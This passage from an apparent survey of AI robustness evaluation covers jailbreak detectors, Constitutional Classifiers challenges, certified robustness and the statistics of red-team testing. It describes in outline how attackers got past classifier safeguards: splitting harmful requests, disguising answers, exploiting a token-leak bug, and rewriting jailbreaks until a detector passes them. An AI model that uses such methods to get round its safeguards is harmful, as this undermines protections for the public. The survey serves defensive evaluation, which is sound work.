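The researchers compared it with the weekly retrained detector on the dataset and on two automated attacks not in the dataset, Greedy Coordinate Gradient and AutoDAN. On the dataset, each method wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests.

| Jailbreaks tested | Missed by the retrained detector | Missed by active monitoring |
|---|---|---|
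| The dataset | 0.2% | 4.1% |
| AutoDAN | 90% | 49% |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | 86% | 21% |

The figures for active monitoring and for the two automated attacks count only jailbreaks that produced a harmful answer. If failed attempts are included, active monitoring missed 18.5% of the dataset. That seems a minor fault, because the tool is meant to find attacks that work.

The retrained detector's 0.2% was a poor guide to its performance on automated attacks. Greedy Coordinate Gradient appeared during the months the dataset covers, but Piet and colleagues included only reusable, human-written jailbreaks that fit in a single message. They considered automated attacks rarer and more expensive. Putting attacks in date order keeps later attacks out of the training data, but it can't add a kind of attack that the collectors excluded.

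A more serious limit is that Piet and colleagues assume the attacker does not know about the detector or try to evade it. The people who wrote these exploits in 2023 were trying to beat chatbots' own safety training. The rise to 5.5% therefore shows how quickly a detector becomes less effective when nobody is trying to evade it. Someone who could query the detector might rewrite a jailbreak until it passed. Self-labelling could make this worse, because each jailbreak the detector accepts goes into the next week's training data labelled as harmless.

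### Choosing attacks to train on

Designers can also prepare for future attacks by generating artificial ones and training on them, but they need to choose which generator to use. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the usual measures of a good attack identify the generators that help most against later human attackers.

Sinha and colleagues' main test used Adversarial NLI, a dataset that crowd workers produced in three rounds. In this task, a classifier reads a passage and a statement, then decides whether the passage supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. In the first round, workers wrote statements to fool a classifier. The dataset's creators then trained stronger classifiers, partly on the results, and workers attacked those in the next two rounds. Sinha and colleagues trained their own classifier on the first round,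 added artificial examples from one generator at a time, and tested it on the later rounds.

TextFooler, a popular generator, replaces the words that most affect the classifier's decision with similar ones. Sinha and colleagues also built two generators by training language models to imitate the human attacks from round 1. One of them, ICE, also steers the text during generation so that the intended label stays correct.

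| Generator | Attack success rate | Labels correct | Accuracy on round 2 after training | Accuracy on round 3 after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (human attacks from round 1 only) | | | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 98% | 51% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Simple imitation | 87% | 39% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| ICE | 88% | 78% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

The success rates are for attacks on the classifier trained only on round 1. TextFooler had the highest success rate, but training on its output lowered accuracy on round 2 by almost five points and raised it on round 3 by less than one. This training also cut accuracy on round 1 from 44.1% to 24.1%. Both imitation methods did far better than TextFooler on the later rounds.

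Label noise, the share of examples with wrong labels, was no more reliable. TextFooler's labels were right more often than those of simple imitation, but simple imitation helped much more. TextFooler's text also resembled the human attacks in round 2 more closely than simple imitation's did. ICE did well on both measures and helped a great deal, so they aren't always misleading, but a designer who relied on any one measure could have picked the wrong generator.

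TextFooler's 98% success rate still shows that the classifier it attacked is weak against word substitutions, but not that human attackers will use them. An attack with a high success rate is therefore useful for exposing a weakness, while its value in training depends on whether it resembles later attacks in some way that current measures don't capture. Sinha and colleagues call their findings surprising and do not claim to explain them.

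The case against the usual measures is stronger than the case for imitation. On a second dataset, of hate speech, simple imitation did not improve performance on later rounds. ICE raised the last-round score from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale of 0 to 1, a gain about the size of the standard error. Even on Adversarial NLI, the best accuracy is only about ten points above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels.

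Nobody attacked the retrained classifiers either. The later rounds contain attacks that people had already written against other models, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers would adapt to the retrained classifiers. The crowd workers also used the same kind of procedure in every round, so the later attacks probably resemble the earlier ones more than an unrestricted attacker's would.

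### A public challenge to a finished defence

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a defence called Constitutional Classifiers. These programs check what a user sends to a language model and what the model writes back, and stop the exchange if it looks harmful. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

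*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier tests. The first was a two-month private contest with prizes of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a domain. Of the 405 people invited, about 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype they attacked also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict to use.

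Anthropic then built a more practical version, which blocked information about chemical weapons and increased refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. This time the company tested it on a fixed set of 10,000 generated attack prompts. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), these succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them.

Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on 5,681 held-out jailbreak attempts, which used techniques and text transformations that had not been used to vary the training data. But they chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset, subject to limits on false alarms, so the score may be somewhat too high. No single transformation got answers to all ten test questions, which they took as a sign that the classifiers also protected against universal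 jailbreaks.

The public challenge showed that this was too optimistic. Participants had a week to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model with classifiers of this kind. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats, and four of them passed all eight levels, all on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the organiser's account, reports that the remaining two used several separate jailbreaks.

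The 4.4% figure is hard to compare directly with the challenge results, because it comes from static attacks and the challenge used adaptive ones. The two tests can be compared on universal jailbreaks, though. The fixed set contained none that worked, but people in the challenge invented one within a week.

Dividing the 4 people who succeeded by the 339 participants Anthropic reports also doesn't give a reliable success rate per person. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first level, so the total may leave out everyone who tried and failed there.

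Anthropic points out that the challenge was in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also chose not to investigate suspicious users or update the classifiers.

### Later rounds of testing

Attackers later found two weaknesses in the first generation of classifiers. They could scatter a harmful request through innocent material for the model to reassemble, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced a classifier that reads the question and answer together. To reduce computation, a small classifier screens all traffic and a larger one checks whatever the first flags. The final version also uses the protected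 model's internal signals.

Paid human attackers tested each system. In the table below, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that, on more than five of eight questions, got at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would give. A universal jailbreak is one that did so on all eight.

| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks |
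|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. Anthropic announced that reading the question and answer together had cut successful attempts by more than half. That claim rests on only two vulnerabilities. If the final version were no better than the separate classifiers, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. Assuming discoveries are independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

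The conditions also changed between rounds. The classifiers protected different models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and the prize structure after the second system. The final version is probably stronger because its design addresses known weaknesses, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The third system's zero is particularly easy to misread, because experts outside the prize programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

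Outsiders also found a way past some of Claude Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* reports that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. By 12 June, the US government had learned of a method that Amazon researchers had used to make the model identify software vulnerabilities, and it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend access.

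Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as a minor bypass, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the bypass does not contradict the earlier result, which concerned only universal jailbreaks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. That figure covers only an attack the designers already knew about. At the end of June, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak for the model, but expected someone to find one eventually.

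Such claims depend on what counts as a jailbreak. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have broken Fable 5, but Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the published examples did not show a jailbreak of its safety systems. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Critical is the highest of five levels on the company's draft severity scale, so if the card uses that scale, the statement does not rule out high-severity jailbreaks.

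### How well each test represents future attackers

The three cases differ most in what the later attackers were trying to beat.

| Test | Source of the later attacks | Their target | Attackers left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreaksOverTime | Internet users in 2023 | The chatbots of the time | Anyone who knew about the detector, used automated attacks or needed several messages |
| Adversarial NLI | Crowd workers | Other classifiers | Anyone who had tried the retrained classifier |
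| Public challenge | Volunteers, some seeking prizes | The defence itself | Anyone who needed more than a week or would not report a success |

The challenge is the best evidence about risk because attackers adapted their attacks to the defence. The dated collections are better for comparing defences because the attacks stay the same for each one. A contest is hard to repeat fairly, since people who have already attacked one defence bring that experience to the next. However, the attacks in JailbreaksOverTime have been published, so anyone designing a defence today can anticipate them.

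Prizes attract skilled people but also influence what they look for. In the private contest, Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports mainly exploited the grading. Some participants turned the harmful question into a vaguer, more innocent one, and others produced answers that scored well because they were so long. A participant could win the prize with half the detail that an unprotected model would give, so there was little reason to develop a stronger attack. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after a classifier had flagged the output. An attacker could have used this error even though the classifier itself had not failed.

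The public challenge began without prizes. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The successes came three or more days later, so either the money or the extra time could explain them. If the challenge had ended after five days, Anthropic would have reported that nobody passed.

A week is also short for some attacks. In the later rounds, the four universal jailbreaks against the separate classifiers took an average of 27 hours each, by the attackers' own estimates. The one against the system that reads question and answer together took 100 hours, which is more than 14 hours a day for a week.

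Thousands of hours from people trying familiar tricks may reveal less than a few days from an expert with good software, as the third system's result suggests. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that people spent 1,736 hours attacking their final version. How reassuring that is depends on who those people were and what tools they had, especially now that language models such as GPT-Red can search for attacks themselves.

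## Proofs that cover every attack in a stated set

However many attackers fail against a defence, the next one may succeed. A certificate is a proof that rules this out for one input and one set of allowed changes. The proof does not depend on how an attacker searches the set, so it also covers search methods that nobody has invented yet.

### An upper bound to go with the lower one

Attacks give a lower bound on a model's adversarial risk, and certificates give an upper bound. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and that have a certificate. At worst, the model fails on all the others. With the 0-or-1 loss, this means that for any attack f

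L̂(m, f) ≤ L(m) ≤ 1 − certified accuracy

Suppose a tester runs an attack and a certification method on the same 1,000 images, with these results:

| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Correct label, with a certificate | 500 |
| Correct label even under attack, but no certificate | 150 |
| Wrong label, with or without the attack | 350 |

The model's true robust accuracy on these images is between 50% and 65%, so its adversarial risk is between 35% and 50%. A better attack may show that some of the 150 undecided images are vulnerable, and a better proof may show that some are safe, but neither can change the results for the other 850. An attack within the limit could succeed on a certified image only if the proof or the code contained a mistake. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for the same models, which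 gives readers both ends of the range.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can be robust without anyone being able to prove it, so an undecided image is not necessarily a weak point. A complete verifier is a program that can settle each case by finding either a proof or a counterexample. For common kinds of neural network, this problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large network. Researchers therefore use methods that sometimes give no answer, or build models that are easier to certify.

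### Randomised smoothing

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) turn any image classifier, which they call the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier that they can certify. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in many copies of an image, runs the base classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label.

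Let pA be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer cannot change if the attacker moves the image by less than

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

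This radius is an L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. At a distance of 1, an attacker could change one pixel by all 255 brightness levels or 1,000 pixels by about 8 levels each.

The proof works by asking how badly the base classifier could behave, given only the votes. Moving the image by a distance d also moves the cloud of noisy copies by d. Cohen and colleagues show that, among all base classifiers with the same pA, the one that loses votes fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Even for that classifier, the winning label's share of the votes after the move is

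Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ)

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. In the example, the share is at least 75% at a distance of 0.3 and at least 53% at 0.6. At 0.7 the guarantee falls to 45%, so the label might lose. Nobody can prove a larger radius from the votes alone, because some base classifier with exactly those votes would fail just beyond it. The real classifier may well be robust further out.

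### Sampling error in the guarantee

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it for each image:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, calculate a lower limit for pA that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If the limit is above one half, put it into the formula, with pB as the remainder. Otherwise, give no certificate.

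If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label, the lower limit is about 0.897 and the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.63. If only 1,000 copies were used and 900 got the label, the radius would fall to about 0.56.

This procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate for a given image, so 1,000 images produce at most one false certificate on average. These errors come from unlucky noise, so an attacker can't search for them, but they still make a smoothing certificate slightly weaker than an ordinary proof.

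Sampling also limits the radius. At σ = 0.5, if all copies get the same label, the method can certify a radius of at most about 1.9 with 100,000 copies and about 0.75 with 100. An evaluator can therefore raise a model's certified accuracy at large radii by using more computing power, without changing the model.

The guarantee is also limited to an ideal smoothed classifier that counts infinitely many votes. That classifier's label can't change within the certified radius, but a deployed program counts far fewer votes and declines to answer when the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the program decline most of the time by moving an image, still within that radius, to a place where the vote is nearly tied.

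### Certified accuracy since 2019

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5. At the time, no other kind of certificate worked on full-size ImageNet images. The result is now mainly of historical interest.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) raised the figure to 74%. Its method uses a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates pictures, to remove most of the noise from each copy before classifying it. The denoised copies contain errors that can mislead the classifier, so the method also trains the classifier on noise chosen to make those errors as harmful as possible.

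In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use a method that needs no sampling. They build a network whose scores cannot change by more than its input does, which means its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. If the top score leads the next by 0.9, an attacker must move the image by at least 0.9/√2, or about 0.64, to change the answer. Calculating this distance takes one run of the network, and the guarantee has no random error.

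| ImageNet model | Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 0.5 | 74% | 79% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 1.0 | 64% | 79% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% |

Robust accuracy can never exceed accuracy with no attack, so the last column gives an upper limit for the same model and set of attacks. For the 2025 model, robust accuracy at a radius of 0.5 is therefore between about 74% and 79%, though this narrow range comes from only 100 test images. RobustBench's ImageNet scores cannot supply this upper limit, because its attacks limit the change to each pixel instead of the total L2 distance.

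These limits also establish which of two models is more robust. At a radius of 1.0, the 2025 model withstands every allowed change on at least 64% of its test images, while LipNeXt does so on at most 41%. The sample is small, but the 95% confidence interval for the 64% runs from about 54% to 73%, still well above 41%. No future attack within this radius should reverse the order, as long as both studies measure distance on images of the same resolution. Each certificate for the 2025 model requires 10,000 noisy copies of the image, whereas LipNeXt needs a single run.

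Ranking models by certified accuracy can put them in the wrong order, as can ranking them by accuracy under one attack. A model's accuracy under the worst attack within a given radius lies between its certified accuracy at that radius and its accuracy with no attack. On CIFAR-10, the largest LipNeXt model has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at a radius of 0.42 and an accuracy of 92.7% with no attack. SmoothAdv, a smoothing method from 2019, has a certified accuracy of 63.4% at the larger radius of 0.5 and an accuracy of 80.1% with no attack. SmoothAdv has the better certificate, but the two ranges overlap, so LipNeXt could still be the more robust model.

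### CLEVER, an estimate without a proof

CLEVER, a robustness score that *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) describes, resembles a Lipschitz certificate. Both divide the model's lead for the winning label by the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink. In LipNeXt, the design of the network guarantees a limit on that rate. CLEVER estimates the rate from samples:

1. Pick random points near the image and measure the gradient of the lead at each one.
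2. Keep the steepest gradient from each batch of points.
3. Fit a statistical distribution for extreme values to these maxima, and use it to estimate the steepest gradient anywhere nearby.
4. Divide the lead by this estimate. If the result is larger than the radius of the sampled region, report that radius instead.

If the lead is 2 and the estimated steepest gradient is 4, the score is 0.5. The calculation runs no attack, so the score does not depend on the choice of attack, but it does depend on the samples. If the samples missed a narrow region with a gradient of 20, an adversarial example might lie only 0.1 away.

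Gradient masking can therefore make a model look more robust than it is when tested with CLEVER, as it does with PGD. If nearly every sampled gradient is zero, the estimated rate is close to zero and the score rises to its maximum, however weak the model is.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, deal with this by approximating the missing gradient, as Athalye and colleagues did in their attacks. This helps if the evaluator has noticed the masking and chosen a good approximation. The score is still an estimate that can be too high, so it can't replace certified accuracy as a bound on risk.

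### Changes outside the set

A certificate gives no information about changes outside its set, and that set can be smaller than its radius suggests. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If an attacker changes each value by 4/255, RobustBench's limit, the L2 distance is about 6.1. A certificate with an L2 radius of 0.5 covers equal changes to every value only up to about 0.33/255. A slight rotation can also exceed the radius.

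*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) mixes the two kinds of limit. It compares certified accuracy for L2 changes with accuracy under an attack that limits each feature separately. Accuracy under attack is higher in every case, by up to 30 percentage points, and the paper treats this as a consistency check. But the attack may make changes that the certificate does not cover, so the two figures are not lower and upper bounds on the same quantity. The paper also computed the attack on a different model, so its figure for accuracy under attack may be much too high.

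*Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection, that a certificate shows an answer is stable, and a wrong answer can be stable too. A classifier that gives every picture the same label, with 75% of the votes each time, would get a certificate for every picture. Researchers avoid this problem in tests by counting only correct answers, but a deployed model has no correct labels to check against. If an attacker changes a picture by more than the assumed limit, the altered picture may get a certificate for its wrong label.

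Cullen and colleagues argue further that certificates may harm security by making users complacent and by showing attackers which areas they need not search. These are good reasons to explain certificates carefully and not to publish them for each input. They do not weaken the case for using certified accuracy to evaluate a model, where the labels are known and the claim states which set of attacks it covers.

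### When the designer does not know the set

*Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) proves that it can be impossible to make a model of limited size robust under every reasonable measure of distance. A simplified version of the argument uses encryption.

Each input contains three copies of its correct label, 0 or 1, each encrypted with its own key. The keys are so large that a small model can store only one. The attacker may replace one copy, and the distance measure determines which. If the designer knows the measure in advance, the model can store the key to a copy that the attacker cannot replace. If the attacker chooses the measure after training, they can replace the copy that the model can decrypt, and the model gives the wrong label. A model three times as large could store all three keys and take a majority vote, which would be right under any of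 the measures.

The extra size needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of copies. Döttling and colleagues designed this problem to make the point, and their result relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. It rules out a general method that would make every small model robust to measures chosen later, but it doesn't show that the same holds for photographs.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, ask what a designer can still achieve by learning from attacks, without a description of the allowed changes. The answer depends on what kind of attacker is available during training:

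- **A perfect attack oracle** either finds a harmful allowed change or correctly states that none exists. With its help, a designer can learn a model that is robust to the whole set, provided that the type of model meets a condition from learning theory. But whoever builds the oracle must know the set, and running it is usually impractical.
- **An imperfect attacker**, such as PGD, may miss harmful changes. Here the guarantee covers only future attacks from the same attacker, and only if that attacker does not adapt.
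- **A real attacker whom the designer can watch** may change methods freely. The designer updates the model after each successful attack, and the guarantee limits the total number of successes.

For example, suppose a designer has 1,024 candidate models, at least one of which withstands every allowed change, and answers by majority vote among them. Each successful attack means at least half of the remaining candidates were wrong, and the designer discards those. At most ten attacks can therefore succeed before only robust candidates remain.

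This guarantee covers attacks that the designer could not have described in advance, but it allows some failures along the way. Those failures may be tolerable for a spam filter, but the guarantee is much less useful where one failure is a disaster, or where the designer never finds out that an attack succeeded.

### The jailbreak oracle problem

Certificates of this kind are hard to extend to chatbots. Researchers have certified some sequence classifiers against a limited number of edits, but a jailbreak may rewrite the whole prompt. Lipschitz methods are also hard to apply because the attention mechanism in most language models has no Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the type of network that uses attention, with certificates comparable to those of older image networks.

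Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) ask a narrower question in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, a paper for the MLSys 2026 conference. For a fixed model, prompt and decoding method (the rule for choosing each next token from the model's probabilities), they ask whether the model can produce a harmful response that is more probable than a chosen threshold. They call this the jailbreak oracle problem.

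The threshold applies to each exact response separately, not to the total chance of harm. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000, and a model has 5,000 different harmful responses, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. None passes the threshold, so the correct answer to the oracle problem is no, even though the model gives a harmful response 25% of the time.

Any particular long response is very improbable, so Lin and colleagues adjust the threshold for length. Their default is one ten-thousandth of the probability of a typical response of the same length. If a typical response of some length has a probability of one in a billion, the threshold is one in ten trillion. Their description of the default as covering jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 responses is therefore too generous.

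Checking every response is out of the question. If the model may choose among ten tokens at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible responses of just 20 tokens. Lin and colleagues' program, BOA, therefore searches in two phases:

1. It samples ten ordinary responses and stops if a judge finds one harmful and the response passes the threshold.
2. Otherwise, it builds responses token by token, discarding any that fall below the threshold. To decide which partial response to extend next, it generates several continuations of each and has a language model grade how close they come to answering the request. For the first 20 tokens, it picks evenly among the permitted tokens, because safety training tends to make the most probable openings refusals.

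If BOA finds a harmful response, that response proves that one exists, provided the judge is right. If BOA examines every path above the threshold and finds nothing, there should be no harmful response above the threshold for that prompt and decoding method. Lin and colleagues call this a guarantee in one passage, but in another they limit the claim to the search BOA conducted. The limited version is more accurate, since BOA considers only the 512 most probable tokens at each step and its judge can make mistakes. If BOA runs out of time before finding a harmful response or finishing the search, it remains unknown whether one exists.

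They gave BOA ten minutes for each of 128 harmful requests. The last column below follows from the other two.

| Model | Harmful response found | Out of time | Search completed, nothing found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31 requests (24%) | 89 (70%) | 8 (6%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17 requests (13%) | 53 (41%) | 58 (45%) |

The smaller model looks almost twice as vulnerable, but some searches did not finish, so the larger model could be the more vulnerable one. The number of requests with a harmful response above the threshold could be 31 to 120 for the smaller model and 17 to 70 for the larger one. BOA is still a better search than sampling more responses. With the same number of tokens, sampling found harmful responses to 11.7% of the requests on the smaller model, less than half as many as BOA did.

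The result of a completed search applies only to the decoding method used in that search. When Lin and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B choose among a fixed number of tokens at each step, BOA found harmful responses to more than 90% of the requests. For 30 of the 128 requests, BOA found no harmful response at the default setting but found one under every other setting tested.

A proof about one prompt does not carry over to another, because changing the prompt changes the probability of every token that follows. On Qwen 3, BOA found harmful responses to 21% of the plain requests, and to 47% after an automated jailbreak called TAP had rewritten them. An attacker can choose a prompt that the proof does not cover. Covering them all would mean repeating the search for every prompt that someone might type, after every conversation that might precede it.

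Lin and colleagues accept that BOA can find failures but cannot verify that a model is safe. Latent adversarial training is a defence that disturbs a model's internal signals during training, and they still call it effective because BOA found no harmful responses at the default setting and only a few (2.3%) at another. A discovery rate of zero can include searches that ran out of time, so it is an upper bound on the model's risk only if every search finished.

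## What a test with no failures proves

A tester can't check every prompt an attacker might type, but can try a random sample and use the result to put an upper bound on how often the model fails. If the model fails on a share p of such prompts, it passes n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the model passes all n, the tester can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of p that makes this probability less than 5%. The largest value that remains is about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is close to e⁻³, which is about 5%.

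Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for surgeons, traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses them all, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%. At that rate, it would answer about 5,700 of every million similar requests.

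The rule needs independent trials with a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a textbook extract, points out. The limit therefore applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as those in the test, in the same proportions. FAR.AI's random search meets this condition for its own pool of attacks. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 in 1,000 tries, so, leaving judge errors aside, fewer than about 0.3% of the combinations in the pool are universal jailbreaks. The pool holds more than 100 million combinations, so it could still contain 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The test sets no limit for attacks outside the pool.

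The upper limit is also a poor way to rank models. If one model passes 520 prompts and another passes 2,100, their limits are 0.57% and 0.14%, but the second may look safer only because its test had more prompts. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious upper limits can backfire when used in later decisions. They recommend combining the result with whatever else is known.

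### The evidential ceiling

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change somebody's mind. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose two possible harm rates, one elevated and one acceptable. Kaur usually sets the acceptable rate at half the elevated one.
2. Decide on the odds, before the test, that the model has the elevated rate.
3. Work out how probable a clean result would be at each rate, and divide the first probability by the second. This is the likelihood ratio, [(1 − elevated rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]ⁿ.
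4. Multiply the odds by this ratio.

If the elevated failure rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, a model with the elevated rate has about a 25% chance of passing all 138 prompts, and one with the acceptable rate has about a 50% chance. A clean result therefore halves the odds that the model has the elevated rate. If the two rates seemed equally likely before the test, the probability of the elevated rate falls from 50% to about 33%.

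With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, even 520 clean prompts give a ratio of only 0.77, which lowers the same person's probability from 50% to 44%. Both rates are well under the 0.57% limit, so a test of this size barely distinguishes them.

This table shows how many clean prompts it takes to reduce the odds by different factors, again with an acceptable rate of half the elevated one:

| Elevated rate | Odds fall to 1/2 | Odds fall to 1/10 | Odds fall to 1/100 |
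|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column to use depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts with even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs the last column.

Kaur's evidential ceiling is the largest factor by which a single result can change the odds within a given testing budget. The strongest possible evidence of safety is a test that uses the whole budget and finds no failures. With 100,000 prompts, such a result can halve the odds only if the elevated rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, Kaur advises developers to stop enlarging the benchmark and look for other kinds of evidence.

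The 100,000 figure is an assumption, and a large developer can exceed it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI audit of about 700,000 samples from ChatGPT traffic. With that many independent trials, Kaur's boundary would fall to about 2 in a million. The audit supports a weaker claim, because Williams and colleagues assumed that it would catch a new kind of misbehaviour only if the sample contained at least ten examples, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Finding none therefore ruled out only kinds more common than about 0.003%, while the rule of three alone would have put that threshold at 0.0004%.

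The number of clean prompts needed also depends on which harm rates are compared. If the alternative to a 1% harm rate is no harm at all, 69 clean prompts are enough to halve the odds of the 1% rate, instead of 138. Kaur's numbers are larger because they compare a model with one that is only twice as safe.

One of Kaur's comparisons is misleading. Kaur says that, at an elevated rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer. Both results favour the lower rate of 0.5%, although the comparison makes them sound like evidence for and against safety. A model with a 1% rate would give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, and one with a 0.5% rate would give two or three, so a single harmful answer is fewer than either rate predicts. Kaur acknowledges this elsewhere in the paper.

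### Why a high success rate is not enough

The same reasoning applies to a skilled attack. Suppose the attack succeeds with probability q₁ on a model with elevated risk and q₀ on a model with acceptable risk. If it fails, the tester multiplies the odds of elevated risk by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). Kaur reports the strength of this evidence in bits, where one bit halves the odds.

| Success rate on unsafe models (q₁) | Success rate on safe models (q₀) | Odds after one failure, starting from 1 | Evidence |
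|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 3.17 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.58 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | None |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 | 0.0007 bits |

The rates are illustrative. The first three attacks all succeed on 90% of unsafe models, but only the first attack's failure is strong evidence that a model is safe. Matching that evidence would take roughly 4,400 clean prompts of the kind in the bottom row. The third attack succeeds just as often on safe models as on unsafe ones, so its failure is no evidence either way.

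An attack can succeed on a safe model 90% of the time if the judge is lenient or the requests are for trivial information, so a high attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show that the test is good.

An attack that is useful for ranking may be a bad choice for assessing risk. A tester can rank models with any attack that succeeds at different rates on them, but a failed attack is good evidence of low risk only if it would probably have succeeded had the weakness existed. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, AgentDojo's fixed template ranked the defences in much the same order as the search by Nasr and colleagues. But the search went on to beat every defence most of the time, so the template's failures were weak evidence of low risk, much weaker than a failure by the search would have been.

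Kaur recommends measuring q₁ on a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. Zimmermann and colleagues planted adversarial examples in image classifiers for the same purpose. In both cases, a real weakness may be harder to find than the known one. The tester also needs at least an upper limit on q₀, which is harder to get because it requires a model that everyone agrees is safe.

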